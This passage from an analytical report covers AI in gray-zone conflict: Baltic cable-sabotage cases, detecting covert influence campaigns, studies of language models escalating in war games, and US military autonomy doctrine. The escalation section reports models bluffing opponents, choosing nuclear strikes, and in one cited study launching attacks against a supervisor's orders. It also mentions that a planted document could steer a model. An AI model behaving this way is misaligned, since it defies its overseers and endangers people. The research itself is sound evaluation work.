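| *Newnew Polar Bear*, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia | A missing anchor, which investigators recovered, and a trail of more than 50 miles on the seabed | Hong Kong dropped the criminal damage charge and imposed fines of about $700 in total for lesser offenses |
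| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | Estlink 2 and several other cables | An anchor on the seabed for more than three hours after the first radio contact | A Finnish appeals court revived the case, but the three officers had left the country |
| *Vezhen*, January 2025 | A communications cable between Sweden and Latvia | Investigators matched the break to the ship's anchor | Sweden released the ship and found no aggravated sabotage |
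| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Two telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia | A drag mark of about 130 kilometers, and the anchor chain still down when the authorities called | A Finnish court jailed the captain and the boatswain, and the captain plans to appeal |

The *Fitburg* case is the best comparison with Nordic Warden, which had been running for almost a year by then. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for "Intentional" Anchor Dragging* (2026) reports that Finnish authorities identified the ship quickly after the cable operator reported faults. Nordic Warden may have sent a warning that nobody has made public, but the published account credits the operator's report, which came after the cable was damaged.

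An earlier warning was possible in principle. The *Fitburg* had dragged its anchor from the edge of Russian waters, and a ship dragging its anchor often slows down, which its AIS broadcasts would show. Cables can also serve as sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment on shore sends pulses of light through an optical fiber and measures tiny changes in the light that scatters back, which reveal nearby vibrations. HM Government hopes such sensors will make it possible to warn a ship before it does damage, and that AI analysis will help establish why a cable broke.

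More time would have helped only if the authorities could have used it to stop the ships. The *Fitburg* sailed on for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the *Eagle S* went on for about 90 kilometers and cut four more cables. In both cases the authorities had already found the right ship but lacked a quick way to stop it, and a risk score would not have given them one.

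### How the courts judged intent

The court concluded from physical evidence that the *Fitburg*'s captain and boatswain must both have known the anchor was down as the ship crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) describes that evidence. The anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. The mark on the seabed reached back to the limit of Russian territorial waters, so somebody had lowered the anchor between the port and that limit. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered this or that the boatswain had helped to lower the anchor, but the court found that the boatswain had actively helped to keep the ship moving after the first call. It also concluded that the aim was to do society as much harm as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage.

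The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million in damages, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing.

In the *Eagle S* case, the appeals court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident. But when Finnish authorities called the ship, the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured, and then sailed on. The court ruled that what happened after the call could not count as an accident. The court was deciding whether Finland could try the officers, so their guilt is still undecided.

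The radio calls worked much like the probes that COMPASS was meant to recommend. A crew might not have known that its anchor was down before a call, but ignorance was a much weaker explanation afterward, so the crew's reaction became evidence. A call requires almost no resources, and in these two cases it revealed more about intent than the ship's track could. It only works if the authorities find the ship while it is still moving, which early detection by AI could help them do.

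A ship's track alone isn't enough to tell sabotage from an accident, because a ship that crosses a cable just as the cable fails looks much the same on a map in either case. The *Vezhen*'s anchor did break a cable, but Swedish prosecutors blamed a combination of weather, faulty equipment and the crew's conduct, according to *Приговор по делу Fitburg* (Savenko, 2026), an article on a Russian news site.

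None of these proceedings established that a government had ordered the damage. Martin reports that officials in several countries around the North and Baltic seas had become increasingly confident that the incidents were accidental and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The *Fitburg* verdict came about two months later and contradicts the accident explanation for one ship. It doesn't establish that the Kremlin directed the damage, because a crew can act deliberately without orders from a state. Savenko points out that the captain's Russian nationality and the port of departure can't establish who, if anyone, commissioned the act.

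Public attribution also depends on which country holds the trial. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) recounts how Hong Kong's prosecutors, after three years, dropped the main charge against the captain of the *Newnew Polar Bear* because they could not locate key witnesses. The captain's lawyers had said the damage was accidental. Finland also had physical evidence in the case, including the anchor, so more accurate ship tracking would hardly have changed the result. Mok argues that countries whose infrastructure is damaged should pursue such cases themselves.

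Russia has apparently been working on methods that leave much less evidence. In the spring of 2026, its deep-sea directorate, GUGI, used submersibles near the Svalbard archipelago to practice deploying a device that disables cables without leaving a trace, two Western officials told Reuters (MarineLink, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise*, 2026). A system that scores the risk from surface ships would be of little use against such a device, since there might be no suspicious ship nearby when the cable failed.

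British, Norwegian and American forces followed the Russian vessels and prevented them from finishing the exercise. This is the clearest example of surveillance changing what happened at sea, but no public account attributes the result to AI. Carns said the operation involved 450 hours of flying and a large international effort. Lord Hutton, a former defense secretary on the committee, doubted that telling the Russians "We see you" had any appreciable effect, and Carns acknowledged that Russia was investing more in its underwater program.

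### Finding covert influence campaigns

A covert influence campaign tries to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Its posts are public, so the hard part of detection is telling them apart from sincere ones.

Analysts can look for influence campaigns in the content of posts. Software groups posts with similar meanings, or searches for false claims and slogans from earlier campaigns. This makes copied text easy to find. But sincere supporters also repeat each other's claims, and a language model can now word the same message in many ways.

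The alternative is to look for coordinated behavior. Investigators check whether accounts share the same links within seconds of each other, log in from the same address, or all began posting on the same day. They then measure whether the overlap is greater than chance would produce. If two accounts each shared 10 of the day's 1,000 most popular links at random, they would have on average

10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 links in common.

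Two accounts that have six posts with matching times and links are probably connected. Rewording the posts doesn't remove this signal, though operators can weaken it by varying the times and links.

Software that flags coordinated accounts will also flag legitimate groups. A trade union may ask its members to post the same appeal at noon, and fans of a singer often coordinate their posts. A campaign is covert when it deceives people about who is behind it. Detecting influence campaigns therefore depends partly on attribution, because an investigator has to find out who runs the accounts before knowing whether an alarm was false.

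Some operators use chatbots to prepare influence campaigns, so AI companies can see activity that social media platforms can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges with a model. A request to translate one comment about tariffs is harmless. If the same account asks for 200 comments from invented Americans, and then for code that logs in to all their profiles, the purpose is much clearer.

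OpenAI has published a series of such cases. Its June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten operations, including scams, cyberattacks and covert influence. It described their origins with varying confidence, calling some "likely" Chinese, one "apparently" from the Philippines, and others "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) listed four covert influence cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), in one case a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad.

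In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that the company had banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described operators who invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticize the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code for automatic logins and polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

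A work report is much better evidence of intent than a collection of posts, because an operator who asks a chatbot to improve a summary for the boss has put the campaign's purpose in writing. In these cases, investigators reached the third step by reading what the operators had written, rather than by inferring a hidden goal from public behavior.

Operators of influence campaigns can avoid being exposed by AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work, so one company may see only a fragment. They can also run an openly available model on their own computers, where no AI company keeps a record. Published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, and the number of cases can't show how common these campaigns are. A list of banned operations also doesn't show how many innocent accounts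 a company banned by mistake.

OpenAI did ban the operators, which it could do because it had access to their requests. The bans' effect on the public is less certain, because a banned operator can open a new account or switch to another model. A campaign may also go ahead after a model refuses to plan it. Measuring how useful a ban or refusal was would require comparing how many people the campaign reached with how many it would have reached otherwise.

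Attribution is weaker than the evidence of intent might suggest. Showing that accounts came from China does not by itself show which office directed them. Outsiders also can't inspect the private records behind OpenAI's conclusions. Independent confirmation would be most valuable for campaigns about AI and data centers, because OpenAI has a business interest in how Americans feel about those subjects.

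### How far newer systems have moved the limit

AI can now provide slightly more information about untracked ships. The mapping of 2017–2021 could show that an untracked vessel was present, while the methods of 2026 can also estimate whether it was large enough to need a transmitter. That helps officials decide where to send a patrol, but AI still contributes little by the third step.

Language models could probably speed up cable investigations. A strong model can compare radio transcripts, port records and tracking data from several countries in minutes, and flag where a crew's statement conflicts with the ship's speed. Finland seized the *Fitburg* on December 31, 2025, and the trial began more than eight months later, so there was time to save. But the facts that decided the case came from the anchor's locking mechanism, marks on the seabed and the crew's response to a radio call. People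 had to board the ship and search the seabed to collect the physical evidence before a model could analyze it.

Nordic Warden's usefulness would be fairly easy to measure. Its operators could record when the system first warned about a ship, when a cable company or patrol independently reported the same ship, and what the coast guard did in between. They would also have to record warnings that led to nothing and the cost of each patrol. A warning that came an hour before the cable company's report would count as a success if a patrol boat was close enough to reach the next cable before the ship did.

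## Language models as advisers and simulated opponents in a crisis

Once a coast guard has found a ship or a group of militia boats, it has to decide how to respond. A large language model could help as an adviser or as a simulated opponent. As an adviser, it reads the available reports, lists possible responses (a radio warning, a protest, a patrol) and recommends one with reasons. As a simulated opponent, it plays the other side in a war game, an exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict and see the consequences. Officers can use the game to try out a plan before they use it at sea.

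A language model used as an adviser should recommend something sensible, but one used as a simulated opponent should act as the real adversary would, even if that is reckless. A model that always favors restraint might therefore be a safe adviser but useless as an opponent, because a navy that rehearses against an overly cautious militia will be unprepared for a bold one.

Escalation, an increase in the intensity of a conflict, is the central test for both roles, because one step too far turns a gray-zone dispute into a war. A small chance of that also adds up over a long campaign. Suppose that following a model's advice adds a 1 percent chance of open fighting to each encounter with the militia. Over 50 encounters, the chance of at least one fight is

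1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

But an adviser that never recommends forceful action will let the militia take a reef in small steps. Researchers have measured how far models escalate much more often than they have measured the losses restraint would cause.

### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country's agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Five models each played ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

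To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels and gave each action a score,

score = 2ˣ − 4,

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack. De-escalation scores −2, posturing scores 4 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so a country would need 30 peaceful gestures to cancel one nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. From the neutral starting point, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 chose nuclear attacks in about 0.2 percent of their actions from that starting point, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one from any starting point. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear attacks about 7 percent of the time. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use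 it." The countries also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

Rivera and colleagues call their study an illustrative proof of concept. They gave some countries conflicting goals, which makes conflict more likely, and they didn't run the same game with human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people, in a crisis much like those at the reef. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese maritime militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half of the game, the president has used the weapon, and a misfire has caused casualties among the militia. China then either escalates or tries to keep things as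 they are. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams playing the same game, 80 times for each version of the instructions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But this count gives every action equal weight, so it can hide a difference on an action that could start a war. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese boats. It did so more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

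The simulated team members hardly argued with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. This is a serious defect in a simulated opponent, which may have to play both cautious and reckless militia commanders.

### What later models do

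The models of 2024 are now several generations old. Later models role-play more convincingly and rarely choose nuclear war when asked a single question, but some still escalate to high levels of conflict in longer games.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, and the company Scale AI, tested seven models that came between the two groups, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India.

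In some scenarios, the researchers added a middle option, such as a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation. Gemini then mostly chose it, whichever country it was advising. Gray-zone conflict consists roughly of these middle options. A test that offers only peace or force can therefore make a model look warlike when it would have chosen something in between.

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 9,514 prompts, running each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

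This time, the models were most aggressive when advising North Korea, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time. They did so about 10 percent of the time for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine countries. In 2025 the United States had been one of the two countries most likely to receive forceful advice. The questions and models differed, but the change is a reason to doubt that a language model simply favors or restrains a particular country. Some of the variation between countries may also be realistic, since their nuclear policies differ.

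*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used long games instead of single questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They chose their actions secretly and at the same time, and could depart from what they had announced. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

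The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's credibility without being told to. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Once it moved to more serious actions, it usually went further than it had announced. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them.

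Nuclear use was very rare in Jensen and colleagues' test but occurred in almost all of Payne's games. The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. They averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setup, in which two nuclear powers fought over territory until one of them won.

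Deadlines also made a large difference. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack. The win rates alone are weak evidence, because if deadlines made no difference, all six wins would still fall in the eight deadline games by chance about 3 percent of the time. Payne also points out that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

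*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that 65 percent of games among four models ended in war under the basic rules. When the models learned that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, even with Anthropic's Sonnet model, which had no wars under the basic rules. Game theorists would expect something like this, because nobody has to worry about retaliation after the last round, so attacking then becomes more attractive. Each side can foresee that and has a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each round before that, back to the first.

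Real disputes over reefs have no fixed last round, but a user can easily create one by accident by mentioning a deadline. An officer who asks how to get the boats to leave "before Friday's summit" may receive more aggressive advice than one who gives no deadline. Allowing the models to communicate reduced the number of wars, which is a reason to include radio calls and private messages in any war game about the gray zone.

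None of these tests includes the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests also used different scenarios and scoring, so they can't show whether models in general have become more or less warlike since 2024.

### Stable character or reaction to wording

Researchers disagree about whether such games reveal something lasting about a model or mostly reflect the question's setup. Payne argues that the models have distinctive strategic personalities, though these depend on context. He calls Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman", and notes that an earlier tournament of simpler games, with nearly 32,000 decisions, found similar differences among the companies' models. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain in their answers to the questions about escalation.

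But one answer from a model is a poor guide to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts about escalation, and for 24 percent of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a threat 20 percent of the time when asked the same question. If five staff officers each ask once, the chance that at least one of them is told to make a threat is

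1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

An officer who already wants a tougher response could keep asking until the model recommends one, then show the commander only that answer. A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on questions about escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

A model's decision to use nuclear weapons can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models choose the last move of a board game in which their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent couldn't retaliate. The instructions contained no moral language and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. In one version, the model's side was already winning easily, so a nuclear attack was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40 percent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese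 runs.

To find the cause, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. Given the English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Without a language instruction, it had launched in 40 percent, so the instruction to reason in English raised the rate even though the situation was the same. In those original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral words and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by memories of the atomic bombings, brings human suffering into the reasoning. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

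GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, so its results show how much the setting matters.

| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | A single question about a crisis, with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest with another nuclear power | Used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games |
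| Payne, with a deadline | A similar contest with a fixed end | Used them in every game, but never deliberately chose all-out war |
| Touchent | The last move of a board game against an opponent who can't retaliate | Launched a nuclear attack in 93 to 100 percent of runs |

Even the models' apparent personalities may come partly from their instructions. Payne's simulation described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but it may have been playing the role it was given. Following a role is useful in a simulated opponent, and it is an improvement on the models of 2024, which did not follow even extreme descriptions. In an adviser, however, the same ability means a careless phrase in the instructions can change the advice.

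In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) treat this sensitivity as encouraging. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times under each condition. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, reduced the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

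The experiment shows that users have some control over a model's behavior, but it is a weak argument against restrictions. If fifty words can make a model less aggressive, a different fifty could probably make it more aggressive, and an adversary might introduce them through a planted document. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave up every disputed territory would have scored very well.

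A model's tendencies seem to hold only under particular conditions. A military that wants to know how a model will behave as an adviser has to test the whole system it plans to use, including the instructions, documents and tools, and repeat each question many times. If the developer updates the model or an officer rewrites the instructions, the old results may no longer apply.

### Human players as a standard

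The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game weren't especially peaceful, so a model that escalates more than people do isn't necessarily making an error. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first half did so again 94 percent of the time in the second. Teams that had tried to calm things down still became aggressive 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

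Human players have been cautious in games set in the gray zone. CSIS's *Eyes Everywhere*, by Ian Williams, describes an exercise the center ran in 2021 for intelligence, diplomatic and military professionals. In one scenario, American aircraft in Djibouti come under electronic attack from an unknown source. In another, Russia sends more and more civilians to Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, then brings in military equipment under cover of mining, and finally sends troops to "protect" its citizens.

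None of the teams received complete intelligence, and most preferred to wait for more rather than draw conclusions from what they had. They worried that a bold response, or even a close reconnaissance flight, could start a conflict nobody wanted. By the time they understood what Russia was doing on Svalbard, many thought its forces were too well established to remove without unacceptable consequences. No player was eager to risk war with a nuclear power over little-known islands.

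Payne's models made the opposite mistake. They never conceded anything, even when they were losing badly, while the players at CSIS were ready to accept a loss that earlier action might have prevented. Neither would be a good standard for an adviser. The best response on Svalbard was probably early and limited, such as inspecting the mines before any troops arrived. If an experiment measured only escalation, the players who waited would score well.

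The exercise is also weak evidence about people in general. Williams doesn't report the number of players or a count of their decisions. General Atomics, which makes surveillance drones, supported the event, and the commentary recommends greater use of uncrewed aircraft. The players probably did want more intelligence, but that preference also favored the sponsor's business.

Lamparth and colleagues cite John Emery's history of political and military games at RAND in the 1950s. When the US military replaced human players with computer models, the play became more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. Emery attributes this to the moral weight people feel when making such a decision, even in a game. Language models might reflect some of that feeling because they learn from human writing, but they also learn from Cold War strategists who discussed nuclear weapons as usable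 tools. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write much more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

People may also be less restrained than history suggests, since luck may have helped keep past crises from turning nuclear. Payne notes that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but there have been only about 80 years in which it could have happened.

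A model that simulates an opponent should be compared with the particular adversary it represents. Most of Lamparth's experts had an American perspective, so a model that matched them perfectly would be a poor stand-in for a Chinese militia commander. Researchers could test a simulated commander by having it replay past encounters at a reef and checking whether it predicts what the militia did. The encounters would have to be recent enough not to appear in the model's training data. DARPA's Kallisti program also needs this kind of prediction. Few navies would publish the test results, however.

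### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a way to divide work between machines and people. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they describe AI as a technology that makes prediction, meaning filling in missing information, cheaper. Decisions also require data, as well as judgment about which goals matter and how much. As prediction becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and data and judgment become more valuable. AI should therefore make human judgment in war more important.

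Suppose a model estimates a 15 percent chance that the boats at a reef are preparing a blockade. A patrol would prevent the blockade but might provoke a clash, and the commander rates that risk as 10 points of harm. If losing the reef would be 50 points of harm, the patrol prevents an expected 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points, which is less than 10, so he should wait. If losing it would be 100 points, the patrol prevents an expected 15, and he should send the ship. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on how much the reef is worth, which data about the boats can't show.

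Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in some logistics work, and worst in strategy and command. Gray-zone conflict is difficult for AI on both counts, because adversaries hide or falsify data and governments often disagree about how much a disputed reef matters.

Goldfarb and Lindsay made their argument before there were language models that reason at length. Such a model can estimate the chance of a blockade, but it can also propose goals, weigh them against the risks and defend its choice, which looks a lot like judgment. If a model did this as well as an experienced commander, people would lose some of the advantage they describe.

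So far, longer reasoning hasn't reliably produced better judgment in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less common, and models launched nuclear attacks against a supervisor's orders. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but then escalated sharply. Gemini correctly noted that an opponent's false alarms might conceal a real attack, but it still predicted restraint and lost the game on that turn.

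Research is a useful comparison because it also requires people to decide what matters, and experts can grade the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

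These weaknesses would matter in a crisis. An adviser that settles for its first idea may overlook the radio call that would have answered the question. A commander also shouldn't ask a model to choose between its own plan and the staff's. But the gap is closing quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models had averaged 65 percent a month earlier. If such progress continues, models may soon match professionals at tasks that now seem to require judgment, at least where someone can describe a good result.

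Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument still holds for the part of judgment that concerns values. How readily Sonnet would launch an unnecessary nuclear attack depended on the language it reasoned in, so its answer didn't reflect stable values. Even a consistent model would only apply values that its developers and users had given it, and a government has to answer to its citizens for the choice of those values. But human judgment doesn't improve just because it matters more, and a tired commander with automation bias may simply approve the first option on the list.

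### DISCORD and the choice of options

DARPA is now trying to produce that list automatically. In May 2026 it asked for proposals for Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD), part of a wider Pentagon effort in AI simulation called Ender's Foundry. According to DARPA's *DISCORD*, the program will build a "tactics engine" that combines detailed simulation with live sensor data and adapts its suggestions as conditions change. DARPA doesn't specify whether the engine should use a language model.

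The engine is supposed to offer commanders a range of very different strategies instead of a single best one. DARPA says this lets commanders apply their own experience when they choose, and makes it harder for an adversary to predict or sabotage the force, which won't always follow the engine's top-ranked plan. For example, if a navy always sends two ships from the north when the boats gather, the adversary will soon learn to have boats waiting there.

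This division of labor is close to the one Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend, but whoever designs the list of options also exercises judgment. Gemini's advice changed when researchers added a middle option between force and no force. In a small check of the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, and all 14 arms control alternatives involved conditional cooperation. A list of ten ways to position ships may still omit calling the boats on the radio or complaining to their government.

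An engine that searches through thousands of simulated battles will find whatever works against the simulated opponent, including tricks that exploit errors in how that opponent is modeled. If the simulated militia always retreats when a patrol ship comes within a mile, the engine will learn to recommend close approaches, even though a real crew might ram the ship. Live data would correct the militia boats' positions but not necessarily the false assumption about how their crews react.

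Proposals for DISCORD were due in July 2026, so there are no results yet. A good test would try its tactics against human players whose behavior never appeared in the simulation, and would include cases in which the best move is to do nothing for a day. The scoring would have to penalize both losing a reef through delay and causing an unintended clash, or the engine would learn to avoid only one.

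## Doctrine, authority and limits below the threshold of war

The main American rules on military autonomy are about weapons, but gray-zone conflict depends more on software used to judge who is behind an act, recommend a response or influence what people think. If DISCORD's tactics engine advised a navy to send a patrol ship close to the boats at a reef, and a boat rammed the ship, the advice might have started a war. The rules would still not cover the engine, because no machine chose a target or fired at it.

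### What the weapons directive covers

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. An armed drone boat that searches for militia vessels and fires on them would be autonomous, because "militia boats" is too broad a class to count as an operator's selection. It would be semi-autonomous if an officer sent it against one particular flotilla.

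US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Testers must check a weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get operator input before continuing. The people responsible for the weapon must be able to understand and audit its technology and data.

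Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defenses, such as those that protect a crewed ship from missile attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. As Lawfare points out, the directive bans no type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does.

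### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't apply to software that estimates the chance of a blockade, recommends a probe or writes posts for a foreign audience. The directive's testing rules apply to a boat classifier that points out targets to the operator of a missile system, because it is then part of a weapon, but not to the same classifier when it helps a commander decide where to send a patrol.

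The directive wouldn't work well if extended word for word to such software, because its measure of failure is "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or things that commanders didn't mean to target. Suppose a program wrongly predicts a blockade, and the commander sends a ship that provokes a clash. The commander meant to send the ship, and it may never have fired at the wrong target. A program that shapes opinion may do harm through thousands of small changes in what people believe, with no single moment when an operator could intervene. Rules for these systems would have to count other errors, such as false accusations, avoidable provocations and campaigns that nobody noticed.

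CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to the software that chooses targets and directs weapons. Its formal definition still requires the software to select and engage targets by itself, so advice about a patrol ship would still not be covered. But the paper also suggests covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include almost any advice in a tense standoff. Neither version would cover an influence campaign that caused no physical harm. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

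The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It doesn't apply to the CIA, and no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The US Coast Guard, which often deals with suspicious fishing boats, is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security.

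Software outside the directive is still subject to some rules. The Pentagon adopted five principles for all its AI in 2020, one of which requires testing within each system's defined uses. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI throughout the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding for software that infers intent, because an adversary will try to create such conditions.

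The order also prohibits using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the order's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The order gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, so a newer text may differ from the 2023 version.

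### Who is responsible for irregular warfare

The Pentagon's instruction on irregular warfare, number 3000.07, covers many of the activities that the weapons directive leaves out. It divides the work among more than twenty offices and commands. These have the most to do with AI:

| Office | Task under the instruction |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Include the needs of irregular warfare in programs that develop AI for analysis and decision support |
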